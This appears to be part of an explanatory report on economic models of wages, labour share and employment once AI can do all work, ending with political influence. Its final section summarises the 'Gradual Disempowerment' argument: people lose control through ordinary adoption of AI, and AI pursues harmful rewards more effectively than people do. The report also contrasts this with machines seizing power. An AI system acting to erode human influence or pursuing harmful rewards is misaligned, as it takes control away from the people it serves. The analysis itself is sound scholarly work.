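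## Models of wages when machines can do all work

Comparative advantage determines which jobs people will be left with, but not what those jobs will pay. To estimate wages, economists have to model a whole economy and decide what would still be scarce once machines could do every job. Their results range from wages that rise forever to wages too low to buy food.

### Restrepo's two premises

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that for every kind of work, some finite amount of compute can replace a person, and that the world's compute is finite at any moment but keeps growing without limit. In this model, a company that knows how to automate a job may still hire a person if the compute costs more than the worker.

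The first premise covers physical and social work too. Restrepo grants that a therapist's human touch may be hard to copy, but he thinks enough compute can make up for it. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked that touch. In *Discussion*, a published reply, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object that no amount of compute could replace athletes, for the reason Tracey gave about Usain Bolt. They add that this limit may not matter much for growth, because AI needs to do only enough of the work for output to keep rising.

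Restrepo then divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, moving goods and doing science, must increase for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work can stay fixed while everything else grows. His examples of supplementary work include crafts, hospitality, live performance and, possibly, academic economics.

### Why people and AI don't fully specialise

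An example with invented numbers illustrates the model. Suppose an economy has 100 people, and each unit of output takes one unit of farming and one unit of research, so both are bottlenecks. A person can do one unit of either in a year. Replacing that person takes 1 unit of compute in farming and 4 in research. Without AI, half the people farm and half do research, and they produce 50 units of output a year, or 0.5 per person.

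By comparative advantage, people should do research, where each of them saves the most compute, and AI should farm. With 100 units of compute, AI's 100 units of farming match people's 100 units of research, and output is 100. With 1,000 units of compute, AI could do 1,000 units of farming, but people would still do only 100 units of research, so output would stay at 100. If AI instead uses the 1,000 units of compute to do 280 units of farming and 180 of research, people's 100 units bring total research to 280, and output rises to 280.

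Restrepo shows that the same thing happens in any economy that meets his premises. AI ends up doing some of every kind of bottleneck work, because output can't keep growing if any kind depends only on a fixed number of people. He points out that Ricardo's principle doesn't require both sides to specialise. When one country is much larger than the other, the larger one makes both goods, and its costs set their relative price.

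Once AI does all bottleneck work, output takes a simple form (leaving out supplementary work that only people do):

output = A × (world's compute + compute needed to replace all the workers)

A is the output that one more unit of compute produces. In the example, a unit of output takes 5 units of compute (1 for farming and 4 for research), so A is 1/5 and output is (1,000 + 100 × 4)/5 = 280. One more researcher is worth exactly as much as 4 more units of compute, so the wage is 4 × 1/5 = 0.8. More compute doesn't change it:

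| Compute | Output | Wage per person | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 280 | 0.8 | 29% |
| 10,000 | 2,080 | 0.8 | 3.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 200,080 | 0.8 | 0.04% |

Workers are never poorer than they were without AI, but nearly all the growth goes to whoever owns the compute.

Supplementary work doesn't change this result. It may give people familiar jobs but not rising pay, because the cost of compute caps a potter's pay just as it capped the doctor's in Smith's example.

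### How small the labour share could get

In Restrepo's limit, the labour share can't exceed the human part of all the compute in the economy:

highest labour share = H / (Q + H)

Q is the world's compute, and H is the compute needed to replace everyone. A rough proxy for H is 8 × 10^24 flops, which is 8 billion people times the central estimate of 10^15 flops per brain.

Restrepo put the world's compute at 10^21 flops, which is now too low. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues reported in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* (August 2026) that, by Epoch AI's estimates, the world had about 20 million AI chips and was on course for about 200 million by the end of 2028. At 10^15 flops per chip, which is low for the newest ones, the total is 2 × 10^22 flops now and 2 × 10^23 at the end of 2028.

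| World compute (flops) | Highest labour share |
|---|---|
| 10^21 (Restrepo's figure) | 99.99% |
| 2 × 10^22 (2026) | 99.8% |
| 2 × 10^23 (end of 2028) | 98% |
| 8 × 10^24 | 50% |
| 10^27 | 0.8% |

The high figures suggest that if AGI arrived tomorrow and needed as much compute as a brain, there would be far too few chips to replace most workers. They are not a forecast that workers will soon receive 98% of income, because the formula gives a maximum and applies only after AI can do all bottleneck work.

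Growing from 2 × 10^22 to 10^27 flops would take about nine years at the 3.3-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI has measured since 2022, but the energy required makes that unlikely. Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* reports Stanford University's estimate that AI data centres drew 29.6 gigawatts in late 2025, when they held the equivalent of about 17 million H100 chips, or about 1.7 kilowatts per H100. At the same efficiency, 10^27 flops would take about 1,700 terawatts, more than 80 times the world's current energy use from all sources. Either chips must become far more efficient or the labour share will stop falling well before 0.8%.

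The larger uncertainty is H, which should measure the compute needed to do a person's job. Nobody knows how that compares with the compute a brain uses. A program might do a bookkeeper's job with a tiny fraction of a brain's flops, while controlling a robot might take more flops than a brain does. If replacing a person took 10^18 flops, the top of Restrepo's range, the labour share could be as high as 89% even at 10^27 flops. If it took 10^13, the maximum would be 0.008%. Better software lowers H, so the labour share can shrink even if no chips are added.

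Pay can be high even when labour's share of income is small, if output grows enough. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that the falling labour share accounted for 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019. They also think further automation would raise wages in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries. But in their theory, more automation lowers wages beyond a certain point, and data from partly automated economies can't show what happens once AI does all the work.

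### Better off than when?

Restrepo proves that total wages with AGI are at least as high as they were before it. His proof formalizes the point that people could ignore AI and keep trading with one another. If moving some workers to a zone without AI would raise total output, a competitive economy would already have moved them, so their work must already be worth at least the old wage. The proof is about workers as a group, so some can still lose.

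It also compares AGI with an economy that has no automation, which is not the economy people live in now. In the example of 100 people with 1,000 units of compute, suppose that AI can farm but nobody has yet worked out how to make it do research. Output is 100. Compute is so plentiful that it earns nothing, so the people, as the only researchers, receive the whole output, a wage of 1 each. If someone then automates research, output rises to 280 but the wage falls to 0.8. Workers still earn more than they would without machines, but less than they did before research was automated.

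Thompson and colleagues raise this objection and consider the benefit to workers "much less assured" than Restrepo does. Restrepo's own account of the transition allows for such losses. If a shortage of compute delays automation, total wages rise smoothly while workers gradually move to tasks that take more compute to automate. If the delay is in working out how to automate the tasks, companies automate each one as soon as they can, and people with a particular skill see their pay drop suddenly when AI learns the last task that needed it.

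### Automation against investment

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, study this drop in more detail. They rank tasks by the compute needed to automate them and assume that AI automates the least demanding tasks first. Automation pushes wages up by making the whole economy more productive, but pushes them down by crowding workers into the remaining tasks. Investment in machines helps workers because it makes labor scarcer relative to machines.

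People stay scarcer than machines only while the automated share of tasks is below K/(K + L), where K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labour. With ten units of capital for each unit of labour, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. In an illustration with that ratio, wages rose until machines did slightly more than 80% of tasks, then fell by about 85%, so workers in such an economy would get little warning from their pay.

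Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios:

| Scenario | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Grows about 2% a year | Rise roughly in line with output |
| Machines can do everything after 20 years | Eventually grows 18% a year | Rise a little, then collapse before year 20 |
| Machines can do everything after 5 years | Takes off sooner | Collapse after about 3 years |
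| A burst of automation leaves a long tail of hard tasks | Grows fast, then more slowly | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

With the values they used, the wage falls from about 1.4 units of output to 0.5 in the two AGI scenarios. The wage would also be 0.5 if machines did no work, so this fall is compatible with Restrepo's proof. Full automation takes away the wage gains from partial automation but doesn't push wages below what they would have been without any automation.

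Wages stay at 0.5 only if technology stops improving in other ways. If AI also speeds up research in Korinek and Suh's model, all incomes rise, including wages. They also find that wages can keep growing if society reserves enough jobs for people, such as judge and priest. In slides published as JVI's *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek gave a chance of more than 10% to each of three futures: business as usual, AGI within 20 years and AGI within 3 to 5 years.

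### Barnett's argument for wages below subsistence

Matthew Barnett, in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, added land to a standard formula for an economy's output:

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c, with a + b + c = 1

Y is output, A is now the level of technology, L is labour (people and AGIs together), K is capital, and W is land, which stands for anything essential that investment can't increase. The wage is what one more worker adds to output, which is a × Y/L.

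Suppose a is 0.6, b is 0.3 and c is 0.1, and AGIs multiply the workforce by 1,000. If nothing else grows, the wage falls by 94%, because so many workers share the same factories and roads. If capital also grows 1,000-fold, the wage only halves, and doubling A would restore it.

Barnett thinks the first kind of fall could come soon after AGI, because companies can build computers faster than they can build railways. But AGIs would also speed up innovation, which could keep wages stable or rising for many years. He doesn't expect that to last, because even 1% annual growth would multiply productivity by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, a figure far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Innovation must eventually slow, and then adding more AGIs will lower wages.

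A halved wage would still be far above starvation level, but people need land to live. In Barnett's formula, the rent on a unit of land is c × Y/W, so a wage can rent (a/c) × W/L units of land, regardless of technology or capital. When the workforce grows 1,000-fold, a wage rents a thousandth as much land as before. If a year's wage rented enough farmland to feed 500 people before the growth, it would rent enough to feed half a person afterwards. Only farming that feeds more people from the same land could make up the difference.

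In the past, wages couldn't stay below subsistence for long, because workers died and labor became scarcer. AGIs would remove this floor, since they can keep working as long as they earn enough to pay for their energy. They also use land more efficiently than people do. The farmland that feeds one person, about a fifth of a hectare, could hold solar panels supplying around 10 kilowatts on average, enough to run about six H100 chips at the 1.7 kilowatts each now needs.

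Barnett puts the chance that wages will fall below subsistence at about 1 in 3 by 2045 and 2 in 3 by 2125. These are his personal judgements, not results of the formula. They allow for laws that protect human workers, customers who prefer people, and the time it may take people to trust AI managers. He is still broadly optimistic about human welfare, because people could live on investments, state benefits or charity.

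### The assumption that separates Barnett from Restrepo

Barnett and Restrepo agree that AI will be able to do all work and that no one will pay a person more than the cost of replacing them. They differ over whether anything essential besides labour and compute is in fixed supply. Restrepo assumes that doubling people and compute doubles output, so the value of another unit of compute stays the same, as does the value of the worker it could replace. If land or energy is fixed, each additional unit of compute adds less than the one before, so wages fall too.

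Restrepo accepts that his proof fails if the zone without AI must compete with AI for land or energy. He expects the harm to be limited because AGI would also help expand the supply of both. He adds that combined income from wages and land would still rise, and that "we own these other factors just as we own labor". That is true of people as a group, but a tenant with no savings owns only their own labour.

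Korinek and Suh added a fixed input to their model, such as minerals, that receives 10% of output. Wages then peak after about 10 years, and labor stops being scarce after 25, even in their business-as-usual scenario, where some tasks always need people. The final wage equals the return investors require on capital, which is 0.14 with their parameter values, compared with a wage of 0.5 in the AGI scenarios without a fixed input.

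Barnett's assumption looks more realistic for the distant future both men describe. At today's efficiency, solar farms powering 10^27 flops would need more land than Earth has. Even chips a hundred times as efficient would need nearly as much energy as the whole world uses now. Restrepo's assumption is more reasonable for the next few years, while AI uses a small part of the world's energy. On this evidence, land and energy are most likely to be scarce when labour's share becomes tiny.

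### Physical work and missing data

In Restrepo's model, some jobs need more compute than others, but the labour share still goes to zero as long as every job needs a finite amount. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, asked how long that would take if physical work needed far more compute to automate than cognitive work. In his example, an hour of cognitive work takes 10^14 operations, an hour of physical work takes 10^21, and each kind accounts for half of the economy. AI takes over cognitive work after about 11.5 years, and the labour share settles at about one half. Physical workers do well during this period because growing cognitive output makes their work more valuable. AI takes over physical work after about 92 years, and the labour share falls to zero.

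Those dates are unreliable. Bara uses 10^22 operations as the world's yearly supply of compute, but that figure is an estimate of capacity per second. He also counts only a billion hours of human work a year, about what 500,000 full-time workers do. Using a full year of compute and about 3.5 billion workers would bring the second date forward to about 50 years. Bara also assumes that compute grows by only 22% a year. At Epoch AI's figure of 3.3-fold growth a year, physical work would last about 8 years.

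If some essential physical task were impossible to automate, people would keep half of all income permanently. That is hard to believe for work where only the result matters, because the human body is itself a finite machine that does such work. Bara's argument is much more convincing as an explanation of why automating physical work could be delayed for a long time. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026) describes the early stage of a split between cognitive and other work. In each of its scenarios to 2030, cognitive wages grow more slowly than they would without AI, while other wages grow faster.

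A lack of training data could also delay automation. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, suppose that AI improves at a task by using records of people and machines doing it, so workers help train the AI that replaces them. If tasks depend on one another strongly enough, wages rise at first and then stagnate while output grows explosively, much as in Restrepo's model. If customers can easily switch to whatever machines make best, AI may take over only the tasks with the most data, and wages can rise without limit. But data from one task often helps AI with another, and if enough tasks are linked this way, AI eventually takes over all of them.

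Farboodi and colleagues expect the last part of automation to be slow. When they hold capital fixed, the share of tasks that people do declines as a power of time. For example, it might halve between years 10 and 20, then take another 20 years to halve again.

Thompson and colleagues also expect a slow transition. They criticise Restrepo for assuming that compute grows, because companies will build it only if it is profitable. They cite a 2024 study of computer vision which found that people would remain cheaper than automation for many tasks for decades, even if the cost of automating them halved every year. Recent data on chips are less reassuring for workers. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing power.

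### When compute runs out of things to do

*The Economics of Superabundant AI* (Garicano, 2025) questions whether there will always be a profitable use for more compute. In its model, people and AI solve problems, and the number of well-defined problems at any time is limited. While compute is scarce, people earn money by saving compute. If compute outgrows the supply of problems and AI can work alone, compute becomes free and everyone who knows less than the AI loses their job. Income then goes to whoever owns the problems, such as a firm with exclusive contracts.

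If every job still needs a person to make a judgement, take responsibility or do something physical, the result reverses. Human time then limits output, and all income goes to workers. Garicano's example is radiology. Demand for radiologists and their pay reached record highs years after programs had beaten them on some tests, because a person still had to handle each case.

Companies can also create new problems for AI to solve, but they have to pay for someone to specify each task, supply the data and check the result. As long as this costs less than the value AI produces, companies will keep creating work, compute will stay scarce and wages will stay positive. Those wages can still be very low. AI that could specify and check its own tasks would also need less human help.

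### The models side by side

| Model | Main assumptions | Wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrepo | AI can do all work; compute grows without limit; nothing else is scarce | Level off, on average at or above their level without automation | Falls to zero |
| Korinek and Suh, gradual automation | Some tasks always remain for people; investment keeps up | Keep rising | Falls slightly |
| Korinek and Suh, full automation | Machines can do everything within 5 or 20 years | Fall by nearly two-thirds, then stay flat | Falls to zero |
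| Barnett | AGI replaces all labour; land is fixed; innovation eventually slows | May rise for years, then fall below subsistence | People's part of it shrinks towards zero |
| Bara | Physical work takes far more compute than cognitive work | Rise while physical work needs people | About half for a long time, then zero; stays at half if some physical work can't be automated |
| Farboodi and colleagues | AI learns each task from data; tasks depend strongly on one another | Rise, then stagnate | Falls to zero |
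| Garicano, AI works alone | Compute outgrows the supply of problems | Nothing for people who know less than the AI | Shrinks as AI improves |
| Garicano, AI needs a person | Compute outgrows the supply of problems | Positive and more equal | All income goes to labour |

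## What buyers pay for and what has happened to jobs

Most of the wage models treat work as equally valuable whether a person or a machine does it. If buyers care who did it, no amount of compute can fully replace the worker, and some people could keep paid jobs even if machines do the work better. Economists have run experiments to measure how much buyers care, and payroll records show what employers have done so far.

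### Do people pay extra for human work?

People often say they would pay more for human-made creative work, as 72.9% of respondents did in *Struggle Premium* (2026). *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews many experiments in which people thought less of the same work when it was labelled as AI-made, as Horton and colleagues found with pictures. The effect extends to music and news headlines. But people spend nothing when they give a low rating or state an intention. In experiments described by Columbia Business School, people valued human-made art more when they saw it beside art labelled as AI-made, but not when they saw it on its own.

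Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, set up a market in simple computer games, with 1,025 American participants across three studies. In the first study, 296 people each designed three games by messaging an AI coding agent, which changed a plain game, such as one resembling Tetris, as they asked. An AI model also designed games alone, by sending the same agent a single message. Participants then stated the most they would pay, up to $1, to play one of these games for at least a minute instead of the plain version. A computer drew a random price, and anyone who had offered more than that paid the price and got the game, so nobody could gain by overstating or understating what a game was worth to them.

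Buyers offered 47 cents on average for the AI's games and 37 cents for the people's, even though people could test their games and revise them three times, while the AI never played its own. A second study recruited 180 professionals, including game developers and graphic designers. Buyers rated their games above the amateurs' but offered less for them than for the AI's. The professionals had expected to beat the AI by 17 cents, but they changed their minds as soon as they read its ideas.

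The AI's lead was 6.0 cents among buyers who knew who had designed each game and 6.8 cents among those who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer made no detectable difference either. Buyers remembered the labels correctly for 93% of the games, so they hadn't overlooked them.

This is better evidence than ratings, but it concerns an unusual product. The human designers also used AI, so buyers were choosing between a person working with AI and AI alone. A hand-painted portrait might have done better against one made by a machine. A minute with a game is also too short for a player to get to know its designer. Conlon and Schwardmann expect their results to apply to the kind of creative work that supports many mid-level jobs, but are less sure about markets dominated by stars, such as music and books.

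### Spending on people as incomes grow

The University of Chicago economist Alex Imas, in *What will be scarce?* (2026), makes a case for human work that doesn't require people to be better at it. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he defined the relational sector as goods and services in which "a human was in the loop" and this is part of their value. His examples include nursing, teaching, therapy, hospitality, live performance and craft. The argument goes like this:

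1. AI makes ordinary goods much cheaper, so people's incomes buy more.
2. As people get richer, they spend a growing share of their money on things whose value depends on other people.
3. Machines can't supply those things, because a machine-made version would lack what buyers are paying for.
4. Spending and jobs therefore move to the relational sector.

The second step depends on income elasticity, the percentage by which spending on something rises when income rises by 1%. If the elasticity, e, stays constant, then:

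new share of spending = old share × (growth in income)^(e − 1)

Suppose a household spends 10% of its income on relational goods, with an income elasticity of 1.5. If its income grows tenfold, that share rises to about 32%. The share spent on a good with an elasticity of 0.5, such as basic food, would fall from 10% to about 3%. An elasticity above 1 can't last forever, since no share can exceed 100%, but it could last long enough to raise the share substantially.

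Farming is the standard example. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than 2% do now, though Americans eat no less. Imas cites a 2021 study by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who attribute over 75% of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes and the rest to changing prices. He also notes that the richest fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, with a larger ratio for in-person dining, entertainment and education.

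His opening example is Starbucks, which tried more automation and fewer staff in its cafes, then decided this was a mistake and hired more baristas. The chief executive credited handwritten notes on cups, but also ceramic cups and comfortable seats, which don't require a person to make the coffee.

Imas accepts that labour's share of income may fall, and claims only that the relational sector will remain a substantial part of rich economies. He is more worried about poorer countries, which have grown by making commodities for richer ones.

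### The value of having what others can't

Demand for ordinary goods levels off once people have enough. Imas thinks demand for relational goods will keep growing, since people want things partly because others want them and can't have them, and the desire to be ahead of others is never satisfied.

Imas and Madarász (2023), in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, tested this motive in four experiments, paying out some or all of the choices for real:

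| Participants | Good | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 118, in a laboratory | Custom T-shirt | The experimenter barred some people at random from buying | Median offer rose from $2.50 to $5 |
| 274, in a laboratory | The same kind of T-shirt, sold by auction | The experimenter barred some bidders at random | With two of six barred, the other four bid nearly 60% more than six bidders with nobody barred |
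| 446, online | Print of a painting by one of the researchers | One, two or three other people risked losing the chance to buy | Average offer rose from $3.67 to $4.35 when the others wanted the print at least as much, and didn't rise when they wanted it less |
| 100, online | The same print | 40 of the 100 would lose the chance to buy | Median offer rose from $4 to $6 |

The auctions are especially informative because removing rivals should make people bid less. Exclusion had much less effect when the experimenter barred the people who wanted the T-shirt least, so buyers seem to have enjoyed owning something that others wanted and couldn't get. But in the third experiment, among people who knew that the others wanted the print at least as much as they did, about half offered more as the others' risk of missing out grew, while a fifth offered less.

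The effect is also smaller than the doubling of the median offer in the first experiment suggests, since the researchers put the overall rise in offers at nearly 50%. The offers were a few dollars, and half of the experiments used students or other volunteers from a university pool.

None of these experiments compared human and machine work, which is a larger problem for the argument about jobs. The experimenters made the goods exclusive by barring people from buying them, and a company could do the same with a robot's products. People also pay for exclusivity in beachfront land and old paintings, and that money goes to the owners.

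In a later experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel, people bid for physical art prints that differed in how much AI had supposedly contributed and in how many copies existed. Being the only copy, rather than one of many, raised bids by 44% for human-made art and by 21% for AI-generated art. Imas concludes that buyers see AI's work as something anyone could reproduce, however few copies exist.

That is plausible, and it is the best evidence that exclusivity favours human makers. But his essay doesn't give the number of bidders, so it is hard to judge how precise the two figures are. The AI prints still gained some value from being unique, and a seller who could prove that no more copies could be made might close some of the gap. Art prints are also much closer to collector's items than most of what people buy, including most of the services on Imas's list.

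### Would anyone refuse a far better machine?

Restrepo's claim that enough compute could make up for a therapist's human touch directly challenges Imas. Suppose a human therapist helps five in ten patients recover and a machine helps eight. Choosing the human would lower a patient's chance of recovery by 30 percentage points. The empathy experiments don't settle whether people would still make that choice. Participants often picked a human even though they rated the AI's replies more highly, but only a few kind words were at stake.

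This objection is most serious for therapy, nursing and teaching, which employ many of the people Imas counts on, because clients there mainly want to recover or learn. It is weak for live concerts and wedding officiants, where clients are paying for the person's presence. Patients might also get treatment from the machine and pay a person to keep them company. That would preserve some work for people, but fewer clients would pay a therapist's fee for company alone.

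Preferences may also change as people get used to AI. A child who learns to read with an AI tutor may not share a parent's feeling that teaching needs a person. In the games market, 83% of the first group of participants already used AI tools, and the group showed no preference for human designers. Familiarity might have weakened the preference, or people might never have cared who designed a one-minute game. Sellers could also profit from false labels, because buyers couldn't tell AI-designed games from human-designed ones without being told. If false labels became common, a human label would be worth less.

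All these experiments measure the tastes of people living now, who know AI as a tool of roughly human quality. They can't show how buyers would choose if a superintelligence made things much better than anything a person could make.

### How many people could relational work employ?

Imas notes that relational industries already employ nearly 50 million people in the United States. That figure counts whole industries, so it presumably includes workers customers never meet, such as hotel laundry workers and hospital billing clerks. Famous performers would provide few jobs, since one singer can entertain millions through recordings.

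One-to-one attention is more promising, because an hour of it takes an hour of somebody's time. If most people have money to spend, they can keep one another busy as coaches, carers and cooks. If a few people own almost everything, the owners' time limits how many of these jobs there can be. Suppose 1% of people own nearly everything and the other 99% each need 40 hours of work a week. Each owner would have to employ 99 people for a total of 3,960 hours a week, or about 24 people at every moment of the day and night. Some owners might enjoy having a staff that large, and some of the staff could make things that take many hours of work, such as furniture. But the number of jobs depends heavily on who has the money as well as on what people like.

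The economist Philip Trammell has worked out when spending would shift to human work. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, he considers people who get this much satisfaction from an amount K of machine-made goods:

satisfaction = 10 × (1 − e^(−K))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. Satisfaction can never exceed 10, however much people have. The amount they will pay for one more unit is what that unit adds, so total spending on machine-made goods first rises and then collapses:

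| Machine-made goods (K) | Value of one more unit | Total spending (K × value) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| 8 | 0.003 | 0.03 |

In this example, spending on a fixed amount of human work stays the same, so it eventually makes up nearly the whole economy. The result holds for any such curve with a ceiling.

Trammell doubts that the ceiling exists in practice, because people keep inventing new things to buy. In a comment on Imas's essay, he pointed out that since the Dark Ages the rich have probably spent a larger share of their money on human performers than the poor have. People are now hundreds of times richer than they were then, but the share they spend on performers is still close to zero. He therefore thinks it is a mistake to predict future spending from what billionaires buy today. Studying a rich lord in medieval England, who had no cars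 or films to buy, would not have shown how an American on $40,000 would spend money in 2026.

Imas argues instead that most households bought cheaper factory goods because they were still poor when factories displaced artisans, and that spending may shift back to handmade goods once everyone can easily afford factory ones. That may happen, but it would reverse a trend of about two centuries. Trammell's objection seems decisive against the view that labour will keep its present share of income, but it is weaker against Imas's more modest claim that the relational sector will remain substantial.

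### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence on what employers have done comes from ADP, which handles payroll for many American firms. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at the same set of firms until June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could help with or do. Software development and customer service are highly exposed.

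They found no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment in their sample grew by about 6% after November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and by about 4% in the most exposed group. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs is now 19% lower than it would be if it had grown as fast as in the other three groups. That gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap.

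This gap opened mostly because employers hired fewer young people. Young workers' rate of leaving exposed jobs fell at least as much as their rate of leaving other jobs, and starting pay for young recruits showed no clear link to exposure. Young workers fared worst where people use AI to do a task for them, while experienced workers gained slightly where people use it to help with a task. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces what young people learn from textbooks more easily than what older workers have learned on the job. If so, AI is removing the jobs in which future experts would learn to check its work, as Catalini and colleagues feared.

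Whether AI caused the gap is still in dispute, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that it did. They examine several other explanations:

- **Education.** Exposed jobs employ more graduates, whose job market may have worsened for other reasons. After adjusting for this, the gap between the most and least exposed groups halves, from 18 points to 9. The adjustment may remove part of AI's effect too, because AI is good at what universities teach.
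- **The pandemic.** Exposed jobs for young people boomed in 2020 and then fell back. Of the 30-point fall since the peak, about 13 points only reversed the boom. Another team, Frank and colleagues, found that exposed jobs were already deteriorating before ChatGPT.
- **Interest rates.** Rates rose sharply in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, but adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to them leaves the gap almost unchanged.
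- **Remote work.** Lambert and Schindler found, using online profiles and job advertisements, that remote work accounts for much of the link between AI and hiring. The link survives in the ADP data.

National data show a weaker pattern. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap between 2022 and 2024 was about 2 points and could have been zero, compared with 13 points at the ADP firms over a similar period. ADP's sample has more large firms and more exposed jobs than the economy as a whole. Other studies also disagree with one another. Johnston and Makridis found that more exposed sectors gained jobs up to 2024, while Tucker found that exposed industries hired fewer young people right after ChatGPT's release (both cited in Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026). Part of the trend Tucker found may have begun earlier.

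AI probably caused some of the gap, because the gap kept widening for more than three years after exposed jobs had returned to their pre-pandemic position. The 9-point estimate is a more cautious guide to its size than the headline 19%.

### American jobs at the end of 2026

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, although economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). Unemployment still fell to 4.0%, because 178,000 people left the labour force. Hourly pay was 3% higher than a year earlier, the smallest rise in almost six years.

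These figures are a poor measure of AI's effect. Immigration restrictions and retirements have shrunk the workforce, so the economy now needs only zero to 40,000 new jobs a month to keep up, compared with more than 150,000 in 2024 (The Straits Times, *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%*, 2026). Monthly counts are also unreliable. ADP's report for November showed a gain of 76,000 jobs (Missoula Current, *Job gains shrivel in November as people flee labor market*, 2026). Hotels, restaurants and bars, which belong to Imas's relational sector, cut more than 26,000 jobs, but one month is weak evidence of a long-run shift in spending.

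Other signs point to a market in which employers neither hire nor fire much. Employers had 7.7 million vacancies in October, more than one for every unemployed person, yet The Straits Times described young Americans as virtually locked out of work. That fits the payroll study, but nervousness alone would also lead employers to hire fewer beginners.

Layoffs were low too. Employers laid off 1.6 million people in October, the fewest since mid-2024, Missoula Current reported. Bill Adams, chief US economist at Fifth Third Commercial Bank, told the publication that AI was restraining hiring in some industries but creating jobs in others. Factories and construction firms, for example, together added 21,000 jobs in November, and the Los Angeles Times credits heavy investment in AI with lifting blue-collar hiring. Samuel Tombs, an economist at Pantheon Macroeconomics, expects monthly job growth to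 slow to 50,000 in the first half of 2027, partly because companies will use AI for more of the work people do now.

Layoff figures leave out people whom companies never hired, so low layoffs don't prove that AI has done workers little harm. In the payroll data, young workers lost ground through reduced hiring.

These numbers reflect AI that still needs people. In 2026, engineers directed and reviewed the code Claude wrote, and the best agents failed most of the freelance projects researchers gave them. Experienced workers may be doing well because they supply what current AI lacks, but a superintelligence would lack very little. Stable job figures also fit Korinek and Suh's illustration, in which wages rise until machines do more than 80% of tasks and then collapse. A fall in the hiring of experienced workers in jobs exposed to AI would be a more worrying sign than one bad month for the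 whole economy, and payroll data up to June 2026 show no such fall specific to those jobs.

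## Political influence when labour is no longer needed

If most people stop earning wages, they will need either a share in the machines or a government willing to tax the machines' owners. Governments look after their citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. People may have gained many of their rights and public services because of this need. If so, AI could take away their political influence as well as their pay.

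### Why governments invest in people

Yuval Noah Harari wrote in *Homo Deus* (2016) that Japan's leaders in 1914 had good reason to vaccinate the poor and build sewers in the slums, because a strong army and economy needed millions of healthy soldiers and workers. In a 2018 essay for *The Atlantic*, he added that ordinary people in the twentieth century had tried to turn their economic importance into political power. He expected people to find it much harder to fight an elite that no longer needs them than one that exploits them.

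Suppose a government collects $100 billion a year, $80 billion of it from taxes on workers' pay and spending. If it spends $10 billion on schools and clinics that make workers 20% more productive, it gets back about $16 billion, so even a selfish government has an incentive to do it. Now suppose AI companies pay most of the taxes and workers pay only $10 billion. The same spending brings in $2 billion, so the government loses $8 billion.

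Voters can still insist that governments fund schools that lose money. The argument is therefore alarming only if votes also lose their influence when governments stop needing workers.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extended this reasoning to the whole of society. Most accounts of an AI catastrophe involve a machine that seizes power or a person who misuses one. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control without either, through many ordinary decisions to use AI where it works better than a person. Their argument has six steps:

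1. Economies, governments and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People influence them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because none of them can work without human labour and thought.
3. As AI replaces people, this dependence shrinks, and deliberate influence weakens with it.
4. Where harmful behaviour already pays, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
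5. Losing influence in one area makes it harder to keep in the others. A company that grows rich from AI, for example, can spend more on lobbying.
6. People could end up unable to command resources or affect what happens, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

American consumers account for about 70% of spending, and workers receive about 60% of income. Companies supply coffee because people want it and have wages to buy it with. Competition pushes companies to rely less on people. A company that keeps people in charge of its investments may lose to one that lets AI decide faster, and employers must pay minimum wages and payroll taxes for people but not for software. Students also have less reason to learn a skill they expect AI to master, which makes them easier to replace.

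Disempowerment could be mild or severe. If the economy grew 1,000-fold while people's share of income fell to 1%, people would be ten times richer than now but have no say over the other 99%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI outbids them for land and energy, as Smith and Barnett also feared.

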